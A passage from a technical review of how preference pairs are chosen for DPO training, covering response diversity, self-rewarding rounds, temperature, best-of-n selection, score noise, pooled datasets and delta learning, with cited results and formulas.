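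Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much the 16 responses differed in meaning, on a scale where zero means no difference. Across 15 tasks, the average fell from 0.32 before fine-tuning to 0.12 for the final reasoning version and 0.11 for the version that answers directly. Variety in wording did not shrink in the same way and sometimes grew, so the final models' responses often had much the same meaning in different words.

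Responses can become more alike in meaning without becoming closer in quality. If a model used to write goldfish poems about loneliness and about lunch, and now writes only about loneliness, its poems are less varied but may differ in quality as much as before. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the variety that came from mistakes from the variety among correct answers. For one set of programming problems, only 38% of the loss of variety remained when they looked at correct programs alone. Most of the loss therefore came from wrong programs disappearing, which makes quality more uniform. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was among correct answers. Losing that kind of variety mainly makes responses more alike rather than closer in quality.

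Preference tuning was not the main cause of this loss. The table gives the change at each stage of training as a percentage of the original variety in meaning.

| Stage | Reasoning version | Direct-answer version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |

A policy can therefore lose much of its variety before the first round of comparisons. DPO reduced variety more in the direct-answer version, which still had more of it before that stage. Each version went through only one DPO stage, so these results do not measure the effect of repeated rounds.

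There are theoretical reasons to expect a policy to narrow further when it supplies its own training data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that DPO makes a policy more concentrated when the sampling heavily favours a few responses, and spreads its probability over more responses when the sampling is more even. In iterative DPO, the policy's most probable responses make up most of the next round's data, so concentration in one round could lead to more in the next. The proof for DPO gives only the direction of sampling's effect, not its size.

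Meta began with fairly simple prompts and moved on to more complex ones. Reward scores for the responses declined over the batches, which suggests that the prompts had become harder. Harder prompts could raise or lower the share of close ratings. If a model used to answer every question correctly and now gets half of them right, more pairs will have a clear winner, but if it gets nearly all of them wrong, most pairs will consist of two bad answers. Complex answers are also harder to check, so an annotator might choose "unsure" without believing that the two answers are equally good. Meta's lowest category combined "negligibly better" with "unsure", so the ratings do not separate answers that were nearly equal from answers the annotator could not judge.

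Meta's batches grew from about 5,600 comparisons to about 249,000 as it brought in more annotators. New annotators may have used "unsure" more freely, and experienced ones may have become more willing to admit doubt. Stiennon and colleagues partly checked for this kind of drift by including comparisons between their supervised model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches, and tracking how often labelers preferred each. The rate stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the labelers' standards had not changed much.

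A developer could separate these causes more directly by having current annotators re-rate some pairs from the first batch. If they rate more of those pairs as close than the original annotators did, the standards have changed. The developer could then sample new responses to the old prompts to see how much of the remaining rise came from the model and how much from harder prompts.

### Measurements over successive rounds

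Studies of self-rewarding training give more direct evidence. In this version of iterative DPO, the policy scores its own responses, and the highest and lowest scorers become the pair. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, with the chosen and rejected responses then scored by a separate model, GPT-4o-mini. The average difference between their scores shrank ninefold over the rounds. The model's internal representations of the two responses also became more similar.

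Wang and colleagues attribute this to the rejected responses improving along with the chosen ones. That fits the example of a policy approaching an upper limit, since the scale in GPT-4o-mini's instructions stops at five points. But the result also depends on how well the policy judges its own responses. If the policy became worse at telling its good responses from its bad ones, the difference measured by GPT-4o-mini would shrink even if the responses varied as much as before. The ninefold drop is good evidence that the chosen and rejected responses converged in quality, but not that the policy's overall spread in quality fell by that much.

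The model kept improving for most of this time. The table gives its results after each round, with MT-Bench scored out of ten.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 6.0% | 11.0% | 15.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |
| Arena-Hard score | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| MT-Bench score | 4.81 | 5.33 | 5.60 | 5.74 | 5.66 |

The gains on AlpacaEval were smaller in the last two rounds, and the other two scores fell slightly at the end. Wang and colleagues argue that DPO's updates shrink to zero as the two responses become alike, because raising the probability of one then almost cancels lowering that of the other. Shen and colleagues conjecture the opposite, that DPO reacts too strongly to similar pairs. Wang and colleagues are right about identical responses, for which the changes cancel exactly. For responses that are only similar, their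 proof puts an upper limit on the updates, and this limit varies from pair to pair. The scores suggest that the updates had not vanished after four rounds.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a wider gap would help. They sampled responses from the original model as well as the current policy, and used the original model's worst response as the rejected one whenever it scored lower than the current policy's worst. After four rounds, the AlpacaEval win rate was 29.1% with this change and 19.7% without it, or 25.7% and 19.9% after adjusting for length. Keeping the gap wide seems to have helped, but it may not explain the whole improvement, because the change also brought in responses from an older model and gave the judge more responses to choose from.

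Convergence can be a sign that earlier comparisons worked and left less for later ones to improve. In *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (2025), a model wrote a reply to a distressed user and then revised it to suit that user better. The revision became the chosen response and the first draft the rejected one. Over successive rounds the two became more strongly correlated, which the paper interprets as the model learning to write a good reply without revising it.

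*DRIFT* (2025) sampled 128 responses per prompt from models trained by different methods and mapped them by meaning. In the illustrated example, the good responses from iterative DPO covered a much smaller part of the map than those from the paper's own method, which takes its rejected responses from real exchanges that left users dissatisfied. This compares methods, so it does not show that variety fell from one round to the next.

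*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) compares the same policy before and after training, though with automatic checks instead of human preferences. The policy wrote groups of 16 responses, and several checks tested whether each response followed instructions. The paper counts the groups in which at least one response clearly beat another, meaning it did at least as well on every check and better on at least one. After training, the count fell from 471 to 138 on one set of prompts and from 598 to 89 on another. A group can drop out of the count because all its responses pass the same checks or because each passes different ones. People comparing two responses can face either situation, but these figures don't measure how often human judges find responses nearly tied.

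The best evidence against steady convergence comes from *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025). In each of three rounds of self-rewarding training, the model wrote four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. A prompt produced a usable pair only if at least two of its four responses had different scores.

| Usable pairs from 5,000 prompts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
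|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3,696 | 3,588 | 3,646 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 3,075 | 2,957 | 3,168 |

These numbers barely changed, though they should have fallen if the responses were becoming steadily harder to tell apart. Three rounds may be too few to see an effect. The count is also a crude measure, because a pair with scores of 3 and 4 counts the same as one with 1 and 5, so the average gap could shrink without making any pairs unusable.

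The judge may also have caused many of the missing pairs. In *Just Say What You Want* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which applied self-rewarding to Mistral-7B, the model gave about 80% of its responses a score of 4 out of 5. If scores for the same prompt were independent, all four responses would get a 4 on about 41% of prompts. Mistral-7B-Instruct lost between 37% and 41% of its prompts to equal scores in the three rounds. A judge that scores this way could therefore produce about that many ties even if the responses differed considerably in quality.

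## Temperature and choosing the best and worst of many samples

The near-ties in the previous section came from comparing the first two responses a policy wrote. A developer can widen the quality gap between paired responses while still using only the policy's own, either by raising the temperature so that the responses vary more or by sampling many and pairing the best with the worst.

### Temperature

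Before choosing each token, a model gives every possible token $i$ a raw score, $z_i$. The temperature, $T$, divides these scores before the model turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the next word of a goldfish poem has a 70% chance of being "bowl", 20% "pond" and 10% "moon". At a temperature of 1.5, the probabilities become 59%, 25% and 16%. At 0.5, they become 91%, 7% and 2%. At zero, as *Utility Engineering* (2025) notes, the model in effect always takes the most likely token, so two samples would be the same poem.

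A poem contains dozens of such choices, and each one affects those after it, so a higher temperature reliably produces different wording. Its effect on quality is less certain, because a poem about the moon may be as good as one about a pond. In a test reported in *Macro* (2026), models edited a text to change a prediction about it. As the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.1 and then 1.5, the edits became steadily more distinct, but the share that changed the prediction moved by a few percentage points at most, in no consistent direction across two models. If the success rate on each text stays the same, so does the share of pairs with one success and one failure.

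A wider spread also doesn't always improve training. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, trained a model on school mathematics problems with iterative DPO, always using a correct answer as the chosen response. Sampling the rejected answers at a temperature of 0.7 produced a better model than sampling them at 1, presumably because the mistakes were more plausible. On general chat prompts, lower temperatures also helped, but only down to about 1 for Mistral-7B and 0.9 for Gemma 2 2B. Below that, the responses were too alike to make useful pairs.

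The two responses can also come from different temperatures. Suppose that on the Bradley–Terry scale, quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 at the lower temperature and 1 at the higher one, with the same average. In the normal model from the previous section, 35% of mixed pairs are near-ties (gaps under 0.5), compared with 52% when both responses use the lower temperature and 28% when both use the higher one. Mixing therefore produces more near-ties than using the higher temperature for both responses. If the higher temperature also lowers average quality by one point, near-ties in mixed pairs fall to 24%. But the high-temperature response then usually loses, and the policy may mainly learn to avoid odd word choices that it would rarely make at its normal setting.

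In *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), the model first generates a statement of intent at a higher temperature, then the response itself at a lower one. In a DPO experiment, this gave higher rewards than a single temperature at the same level of variety, in some cases by more than 25%. On another benchmark it made no difference.

### The best and worst of several samples

Choosing the best and worst samples affects the quality gap more directly than changing the temperature does. In the normal model with perfect scores, the average gap between the best and worst of $n$ samples is $s$, the standard deviation of quality, times a factor that depends only on $n$. The table lists this factor and the results for the earlier example, where $s$ is 0.5. The last column assumes that a separate judge, as careful as before, then compares the two selected responses.

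| Samples | Average gap | Near-ties if $s$ = 0.5 | Judge's wrong labels if $s$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13$s$ | 52% | 37% |
| 4 | 2.06$s$ | 11% | 27% |
| 8 | 2.85$s$ | 0.3% | 20% |
| 16 | 3.53$s$ | Almost none | 15% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few added samples. Going from two samples to four removes about four-fifths of the near-ties, while going from 16 to 200 only widens the average gap from 3.53$s$ to 5.49$s$.

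The policy wrote every selected response, but the selected responses are not typical of it. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, give a formula for how often a response ends up at each rank. For the top rank, it multiplies the response's ordinary probability by

$$n\,F^{\,n-1}$$

where $F$ is the share of the policy's responses that are worse. With 16 samples, a response better than 90% of the others is 3.3 times as common among the winners as among ordinary samples. A response of median quality is about 2,000 times rarer.

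Keeping only the two extremes also discards the responses in between. Haldar and colleagues train on the whole ranking instead, giving more weight to responses further apart in rank. *Ada-RS* (2026) makes a smaller change. It always accepts the pair with the widest score margin, and accepts other pairs with a probability that falls exponentially as their margins narrow.

### Overestimated margins

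Real scores contain errors, so the response with the highest of 16 scores is usually both good and somewhat overrated. The one with the lowest score likewise tends to be underrated. The score margin between them therefore overstates the quality gap, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $e$. Then, on average,

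$$\text{quality gap} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\times \text{score margin}$$

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences in quality, so if half the variance is error, the fraction is one half. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so with 16 samples the average score margin is $3.53 \times 1.41s$, or about $5.0s$, and the average quality gap is half that, about $2.5s$.

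| Samples | Average score margin | Average quality gap | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60$s$ | 0.80$s$ | 25% |
| 4 | 2.91$s$ | 1.46$s$ | 11% |
| 8 | 4.03$s$ | 2.01$s$ | 4% |
| 16 | 4.99$s$ | 2.50$s$ | 1% |

Although the margin is twice the true gap in every row, the order of the two responses becomes much more reliable. The main argument for selection is that even a mediocre scorer can tell the extremes apart, but this depends on its errors being independent. If the scorer overrates long answers, it will often pick the longest of 16 as the best, and repeating this mistake on thousands of prompts trains the policy to write long answers.

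Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the formula in a related setting, where a model rewrites its own instructions and keeps the version that scores best on a small test. With 16 test questions, the best-scoring version's lead over the average version shrank on fresh questions to between 1% and 51% of its original size. Multiplying the measured leads by an estimate of the reliable share brought their average to within 0.6 points of the average on fresh questions, compared with 5.0 points without the correction. The normal model gave overly optimistic estimates where a few versions performed very badly, and the same problem could arise with responses.

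### Fewer human labels

People are unlikely to read 16 responses to every prompt, so the scorer is usually a reward model. The developer can use its ranking to label the better response in each pair. Human judgement is then needed to train the reward model but not to label each pair.

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) tried this on Reddit summaries. They trained a preference model on half of the available human comparisons, used it to pick the best and worst of 64 samples for each new prompt, and then trained a reward model on both the human-labeled and machine-labeled pairs.

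| Training data | Agreement with held-out human labels |
|---|---|
| Half the human comparisons | 70.9% |
| The same, plus machine-labeled pairs from two samples | 70.2% |
| The same, plus best and worst of 64 | 72.5% |

Adding machine-labeled extreme pairs improved the reward model, while adding machine-labeled ordinary pairs made it slightly worse. Pace and colleagues expect doubling the human data to add about one point, and the gain from extreme pairs was at least that large. Gains were smaller when the original preference model was less accurate, so the initial human labels still mattered.

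Pace and colleagues also prove that, as the number of samples grows, the share of correct labels approaches a value of at least $1-2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error the preference model makes in any preference probability. For example, if the model is never off by more than 10 percentage points, this value is at least 80%. The proof also assumes that the policy can produce a pair with a certain winner. The limit on the model's error is demanding because it must hold for every pair, and more samples mean more chances to find a response that the model badly misjudges. They saw no sign of this problem with up to 64 samples.

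A developer can instead use scores only to decide which pairs to send to a separate judge, who may catch some of the scorer's mistakes. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares two ways of choosing pairs of a policy's own responses to label on a fixed budget. One picks pairs at random, and the other favors prompts on which the policy is uncertain and pairs to which it assigns very different implicit rewards (the rewards that DPO infers from its probabilities). Random selection was hard to beat, possibly because the policy's implicit rewards are too noisy to guide the choice.

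### *Finding the Sweet Spot*

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers should sample as many responses as possible to widen the gap between the best and worst. They used two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one they fine-tuned themselves and one official instruction-tuned version. Each of the four models wrote 200 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.8, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored them.

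For each prompt, the researchers calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores. They then picked seven responses: the lowest- and highest-scoring ones, and those closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. Seven responses make 21 possible pairs, so they built 21 datasets for each model, one for each pair, and trained 84 policies with DPO. They compared the policies mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates adjusted for length.

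Pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu-2\sigma$ gave the best results in most cases. For the instruction-tuned Llama, it reached 48.2%, compared with about 24% before training. Pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu+\sigma$ reached 34.6%. None of the 84 policies performed worse than the model it started from.

The usual pairing of best and worst did not keep improving with more samples. These are the results for the same Llama model:

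| Samples per prompt | 2 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, best against worst | 31.9% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 43.0% | 43.1% | 42.0% |

Xiao and colleagues repeated some of the pairings with 400 samples. With the chosen response fixed at $\mu+2\sigma$, the win rate depended on the rejected response as follows:

| Rejected response | Lowest | $\mu-2\sigma$ | $\mu-\sigma$ | $\mu$ | $\mu+\sigma$ |
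|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 39.4% | 50.7% | 48.4% | 46.8% | 35.2% |

The researchers conclude that the rejected response should be at $\mu-2\sigma$. Their results support a looser rule, which is to avoid both the lowest-scoring response and one that scores close to the chosen response. Rejected responses anywhere from $\mu$ to $\mu-2\sigma$ worked fairly well, and differences of a point or two may be chance because AlpacaEval has only 805 questions.

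The drop at the bottom is harder to explain, because the lowest of 200 scores in a normal distribution is on average about $2.7\sigma$ below the mean, not far from $\mu-2\sigma$. Yet moving the rejected response from $\mu-2\sigma$ to the lowest score, with the highest scorer as the chosen response, cut the win rate from 48.1% to 43.1% in the 200-sample experiment. Random scoring errors do not explain this either, because in the normal model the quality gap keeps growing with the number of samples, however noisy the scorer is. The lowest scorers may be different kinds of responses from the rest. Some could be broken text that the policy learns little from, and others could be decent answers that the reward model badly misjudged.

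Xiao and colleagues suggest that the best-and-worst pairs cause overfitting, since they produced the lowest training loss but not the best policy. They also argue mathematically that a wide reward gap flattens the DPO loss and weakens the training signal. But at the start of training, DPO weights every pair equally, however wide its score margin.

Xiao and colleagues recommend using the worst of five samples as the rejected response and the best of all $n$ as the chosen response. With this rule, results generally improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, though with diminishing returns and a slight drop at the end for the instruction-tuned Llama. This fits the argument in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that extra samples help mainly by supplying a better chosen response. But the gain over common practice may be small, because an earlier project reached 48.2% with ordinary DPO on the best and worst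 of five responses from the same Llama model, three points above what Xiao and colleagues got with that method.

### Prompts whose samples are all alike

If all the samples for a prompt are equally good, the best and worst of them will not differ in quality. In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, *LEEPS* (2026) calls a set of samples that are all correct or all incorrect a "zero-variance group". Training compares each response with its group's average, so such a group provides no training signal.

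More samples help if the policy only sometimes succeeds. If it answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ samples include both a right and a wrong answer is $1-p^n-(1-p)^n$. At $p=0.9$, this chance rises from 18% with two samples to 81% with 16. At $p=0.99$, it is 15% with 16 samples. If the policy can never answer the question, the chance stays at zero.

Different wording does not guarantee a gap. *Macro* discards a text if none of ten sampled edits changes the prediction. For Qwen3-4B, an average of only 4.5 of the ten edits were distinct for discarded texts, compared with 8.1 for kept texts. For Gemma3-12B, an average of 9.6 of the ten edits were distinct even for discarded texts, but none of them changed the prediction.

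These prompts are harder to spot when a reward model scores the responses. *BEACON* (2025) drops a prompt if all 16 responses get the same score, but a reward model will rarely give two different texts exactly the same score. In the example where half the variance comes from error, 16 equally good responses would still produce an average score margin of $3.53s$, compared with $4.99s$ on an ordinary prompt, even though the label would be random. Dropping the prompts with the narrowest margins would remove some of these pairs but not all.

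In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) use all the samples to look for such prompts. A reward model estimates the probability that each response would beat each of the others, and they calculate the variance of these probabilities. The variance is zero if every probability is 50% and can reach 0.25 if every comparison has a certain winner. The researchers then trained models on the best and worst of several responses, using the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. In four comparisons, models trained on the high-variance half scored 1.1 to 4.3 points higher on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, than models trained on the low-variance half. Training on the low-variance half of the UltraFeedback prompts still raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 24.8% to 34.8%.

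Guo and colleagues also compared their measure with choosing the prompts that had the largest score margin between any two responses. Their measure did better in all six tests, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. One likely reason is that a single badly scored response can create a large margin but has less effect on a variance calculated from every pair.

Sometimes all the samples for a prompt are poor. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ranked prompts by the average score of ten responses, treating those with the lowest averages as the hardest. Training Tulu, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, on the hardest quarter gave a win rate of 24.2%, compared with 29.5% for an equal number of easier prompts. Taking the chosen response from 20 samples instead of five on the hardest prompts did not help. The disadvantage almost disappeared for the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,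 which suggests that the hardest prompts were a problem partly because the weaker model could not learn as much from them. These prompts may still have produced clear winners, since responses with a low average score can vary widely in quality.

Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) found in *Instruction Quality Matters* that ambiguous or incomplete prompts lowered the scores of both the best and the worst samples. They had GPT-4o rewrite weak prompts before sampling new responses, which raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO from 11.9% to 18.8%. Filtering the original data instead lowered the win rate to 9.0%, whereas Xiao and colleagues got better results from Tulu when they kept only the easiest 30% of prompts. The two projects used different filters and different amounts of data, so the results don't directly conflict. Human reviewers also found that rewriting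 had changed the task in about one in nine prompts.

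## Pairing responses from different models

Taking more samples from one policy cannot extend the range of quality beyond what that policy can produce. Adding responses from other models widens the range, but these responses also differ in length, layout and tone, and a policy trained on the pairs may learn those differences instead of what made one response better.

### Building a pooled dataset

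Many pooled datasets follow the pattern of UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset of about 64,000 prompts. Four models from a pool of 17 answer each prompt (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *More is Less*). GPT-4 then scores every answer on four qualities, including truthfulness and helpfulness. The original release did not include pairs, so users had to choose how to make them. A widely used version from the company Hugging Face pairs the highest-scoring answer with a random one of the other three.

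In the normal model with perfect scores, this rule gives an average gap of 1.37$s$, where $s$ is again the spread in quality. The average gap is 1.13$s$ for a random pair and 2.06$s$ for the best and worst of four.

Later datasets changed the judge, the rule for choosing pairs or the number of models. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference also draws on 17 models, but people judge its pairs. *COIG-P* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents a Chinese dataset in which 15 models answer each prompt and eight of them score the answers. A program draws two answers at random and keeps the pair only if their scores differ by more than two points. Two postgraduate students checked 240 of the remaining pairs and approved about 91% of them.

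*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used 65 models, the largest with 236 billion parameters. Their answers make 2,080 possible pairs per prompt, far too many to judge, so *TaP* grouped the answers into five clusters by meaning. It kept the answer nearest the centre of each cluster, except in the cluster containing GPT-4's answer, where it always kept that answer. This left only ten pairs per prompt. But the method selects for differences in meaning, not quality, so some of the remaining answers may be equally good.

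For Llama 3, Meta drew the two responses to each prompt from two different versions of its own model, with several versions available in each annotation round. The versions differed in training data and methods, so they had different strengths. Even if two versions are similar in overall quality, one response can be clearly better when only one version has the skill the prompt requires.

### Agreement depends on which systems judges compare

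In the 2023 study that introduced the MT-Bench benchmark, GPT-4 and human judges agreed more often as the difference between two models' win rates grew. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among human experts, who read long reports that six AI research systems had written in answer to computer science questions. For each of 200 questions, two experts separately ranked the same three reports, with ties allowed, which gave 600 pairs of reports. The study also compared the experts' choices with those of an automated benchmark.

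| Systems compared | Agreement between experts | Agreement between experts and benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The strongest and the weakest | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| The three strongest | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| The two strongest | 55.3% | 43.4% |

Experts agreed more often when the systems being compared differed in quality. Comparing fewer systems did not raise agreement by itself, since experts agreed no more often about the two strongest systems than about all six.

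These percentages are lower than most of the agreement rates in earlier sections, partly because the researchers counted it as a disagreement when one expert saw a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement over all six systems rises to 82.9% if such cases earn half credit. But half credit could raise agreement from 55.0% to 77.5% at most, so the higher figure probably gives them full credit. If so, the experts picked opposite winners in only 17% of pairs, and in 28% only one expert saw a tie.

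The effect of contrast is also less certain than it appears in the table. Six systems form 15 pairings, so each figure for two systems is based on roughly 40 pairs of reports. The researchers also used the experts' own rankings to decide which systems were most distinct, and this probably exaggerates the difference somewhat.

### Why a pool still produces near-ties

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of UltraFeedback with about 61,000 pairs. The two responses' scores differed by less than one point in about half of the pairs, and by less than half a point in 7,387 pairs (12%).

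Some of these pairs may differ more in quality than their scores suggest, as Landesberg's results with tied scores showed. Jin and colleagues noticed the same weakness in the scores during early tests and switched to comparing responses directly.

But the normal model predicts plenty of real near-ties too. Suppose that each model's responses vary in quality with standard deviation $s$, and that the models' averages vary across the pool with standard deviation $b$. If a developer picks two models at random and takes one response from each, the difference in quality has a variance of

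$$2(s^2+b^2)$$

With $s$ at 0.5, a single policy produces 52% near-ties (gaps under 0.5). A pool with $b$ at 0.5 produces 38%, and one with $b$ at 1 produces 25%. Even with $b$ at 2, about 14% of pairs are near-ties, because a random draw will sometimes pick two models of similar ability. Adding models doesn't lower the share unless they widen the range of ability. In the earlier example, which always paired the same two models with averages 2 apart, only 2% of pairs were near-ties.

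The range of ability also depends on the prompt. All 65 models in a pool can correctly name the capital of France. Suppose that on hard mathematics questions, one model is right 60% of the time and another 30%. Then 54% of their pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. On easy questions, where the same models are right 98% and 95% of the time, only 7% do. The stronger model can rarely give a better answer on these questions, so most pairs differ only in wording or layout. A developer can avoid such pairs by using harder prompts or adding weaker models to the pool.

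### Delta learning

A developer can also build pairs without the pool or the judge by taking every chosen response from one model and every rejected response from a weaker one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested how good the two models need to be. They proposed that training on two responses that differ in quality can improve a model even when neither is better than what the model already writes.

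They began with a feature that a program can count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Using DPO to train it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When both responses in a pair had three headings, DPO left the average almost unchanged, at 6.1. When the responses differed in their number of headings, DPO pushed the model in the direction of that difference, far beyond anything in the data.

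The main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter (8B) model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning but not preference tuning. The responses in this model's standard preference data came from much larger models, and scoring them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. They also tried two other pairs of small models.

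| Preference data | Average score on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Standard Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

On the same benchmarks, the student scored well above both its teachers, Qwen 2.5 3B (57.5) and Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8). Part of the student's gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where its score rose from 12.2 to 36.1. Without that benchmark, its average still rises from 61.7 to 66.1, the same as with the standard data.

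Size is an imperfect guide to quality, because the smaller model sometimes writes the better response. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, so if GPT-4o was always right, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Yet training on GPT-4o's choices instead gave an average of 62.9, slightly lower than before. Either GPT-4o's labels were no more accurate, or the wrong labels did little harm.

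To see how much the gap mattered, Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for each possible pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's responses from one to five. The student improved more as the difference between the two models' average ratings grew, but the gains levelled off once the difference reached about 0.55 points. Improving the chosen responses also helped little once the model writing them was about as good as the student.

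Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse. In both cases, training lowered the probability of the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones. The researchers suspect that this does more damage when both responses are much better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid good behaviour.

### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this result for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes. Each input $x$ is a list of random, normally distributed numbers. The correct class is 1 if $\theta^*\cdot x$ is positive and 0 if it is negative, where $\theta^*$ is a list of ideal weights. A model with weights $\theta$ makes more mistakes the larger the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$, so $\alpha$, the cosine of that angle, measures how good the model is.

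A better teacher labels each input $y_c$ and a worse teacher labels it $y_r$. Training makes the student more likely to give the better teacher's label and less likely to give the worse teacher's. Each input moves the student's weights in proportion to

$$(y_c-y_r)\,x$$

Inputs on which the teachers agree have no effect, because the two labels cancel. Averaged over all inputs, the movement is proportional to

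$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the teachers' weights. The part of this movement that points towards the ideal weights has length $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$. It is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if both are poor.

The rest of the movement comes from the teachers' mistakes and points sideways. For a student of quality $\alpha_0$, training initially helps if

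$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0 N>0$$

where $N$ measures how closely the sideways movement matches the student's existing mistakes. If the teachers are 60% and 55% accurate and the student is 80% accurate, the first term is about 0.05. The second term is usually close to zero when the inputs have many dimensions, because unrelated mistakes rarely point the same way. So the student improves, but only up to a point. If training goes on too long, the sideways movement builds up and the student copies the teachers' mistakes.

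### How small the weaker model should be

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) kept the chosen responses the same and changed only the source of the rejected ones. The chosen responses were programs by GPT-4o that passed all their tests, while every rejected program failed at least one. The students were Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, which the researchers had already fine-tuned on other GPT-4o programs. The rejected programs came either from the original model of the student's size or from a smaller one.

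The table shows how often each student then wrote a working program. The second column is for students trained further on only the chosen programs, without DPO.

| Student | Chosen programs only | Rejects from student's size | Rejects from 0.5B | Rejects from 3B | Rejects from 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3% | 54.6% | 58.5% | 57.7% | – |
| 14B | 60.9% | 59.6% | 62.5% | 62.6% | 61.6% |
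| 32B | 64.5% | 63.9% | 65.1% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| 72B | 65.0% | 65.9% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 67.5% |

The researchers tested 18 combinations of a student and a smaller Qwen model. In every combination, rejects from the smaller model gave better results than rejects from a model of the student's own size. The size of the smaller model made little difference. For the 72B student, the 0.5B model did about as well as the 7B model and needed less than 1% of the computing power a 72B model would use to write the rejects. Results for mathematics were more mixed. On the MATH-500 benchmark, rejects from three of the four smaller Qwen models gave the 72B student slightly lower scores than rejects from a 72B model did.

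Tests had confirmed every label, so the smaller models cannot have helped by reducing the mislabel rate. Cai and colleagues found that rejected programs were more useful when the student was unlikely to write them. They sampled eight programs per prompt from the 1.5B model and selected some that were more probable under the 14B student and some less probable. Training with the less probable ones gave 63.1%, versus 61.9% for the more probable ones.

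The specific mistake in each rejected program seems to matter less than one might expect. The 14B student scored 60.9% when the rejected responses were gibberish, no better than when it trained on the chosen programs alone. It scored 62.0% with failed programs written for other prompts and 62.6% with failed programs for the right prompt. About 60% of the gain over gibberish therefore came from general features of the smaller model's code, not from its mistakes on the given prompt.

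### Learning which model wrote the response

General features of a model's writing can also mislead. If one model always writes the chosen response, anything that sets its style apart from the other model's will predict the label, whether or not it has anything to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive a formula for this. Suppose an irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, appears in a share $p_c$ of the stronger model's responses and a share $p_r$ of the weaker model's. Someone who looks only at this feature, and guesses when it doesn't separate the two responses, will identify the chosen one with probability

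$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|$$

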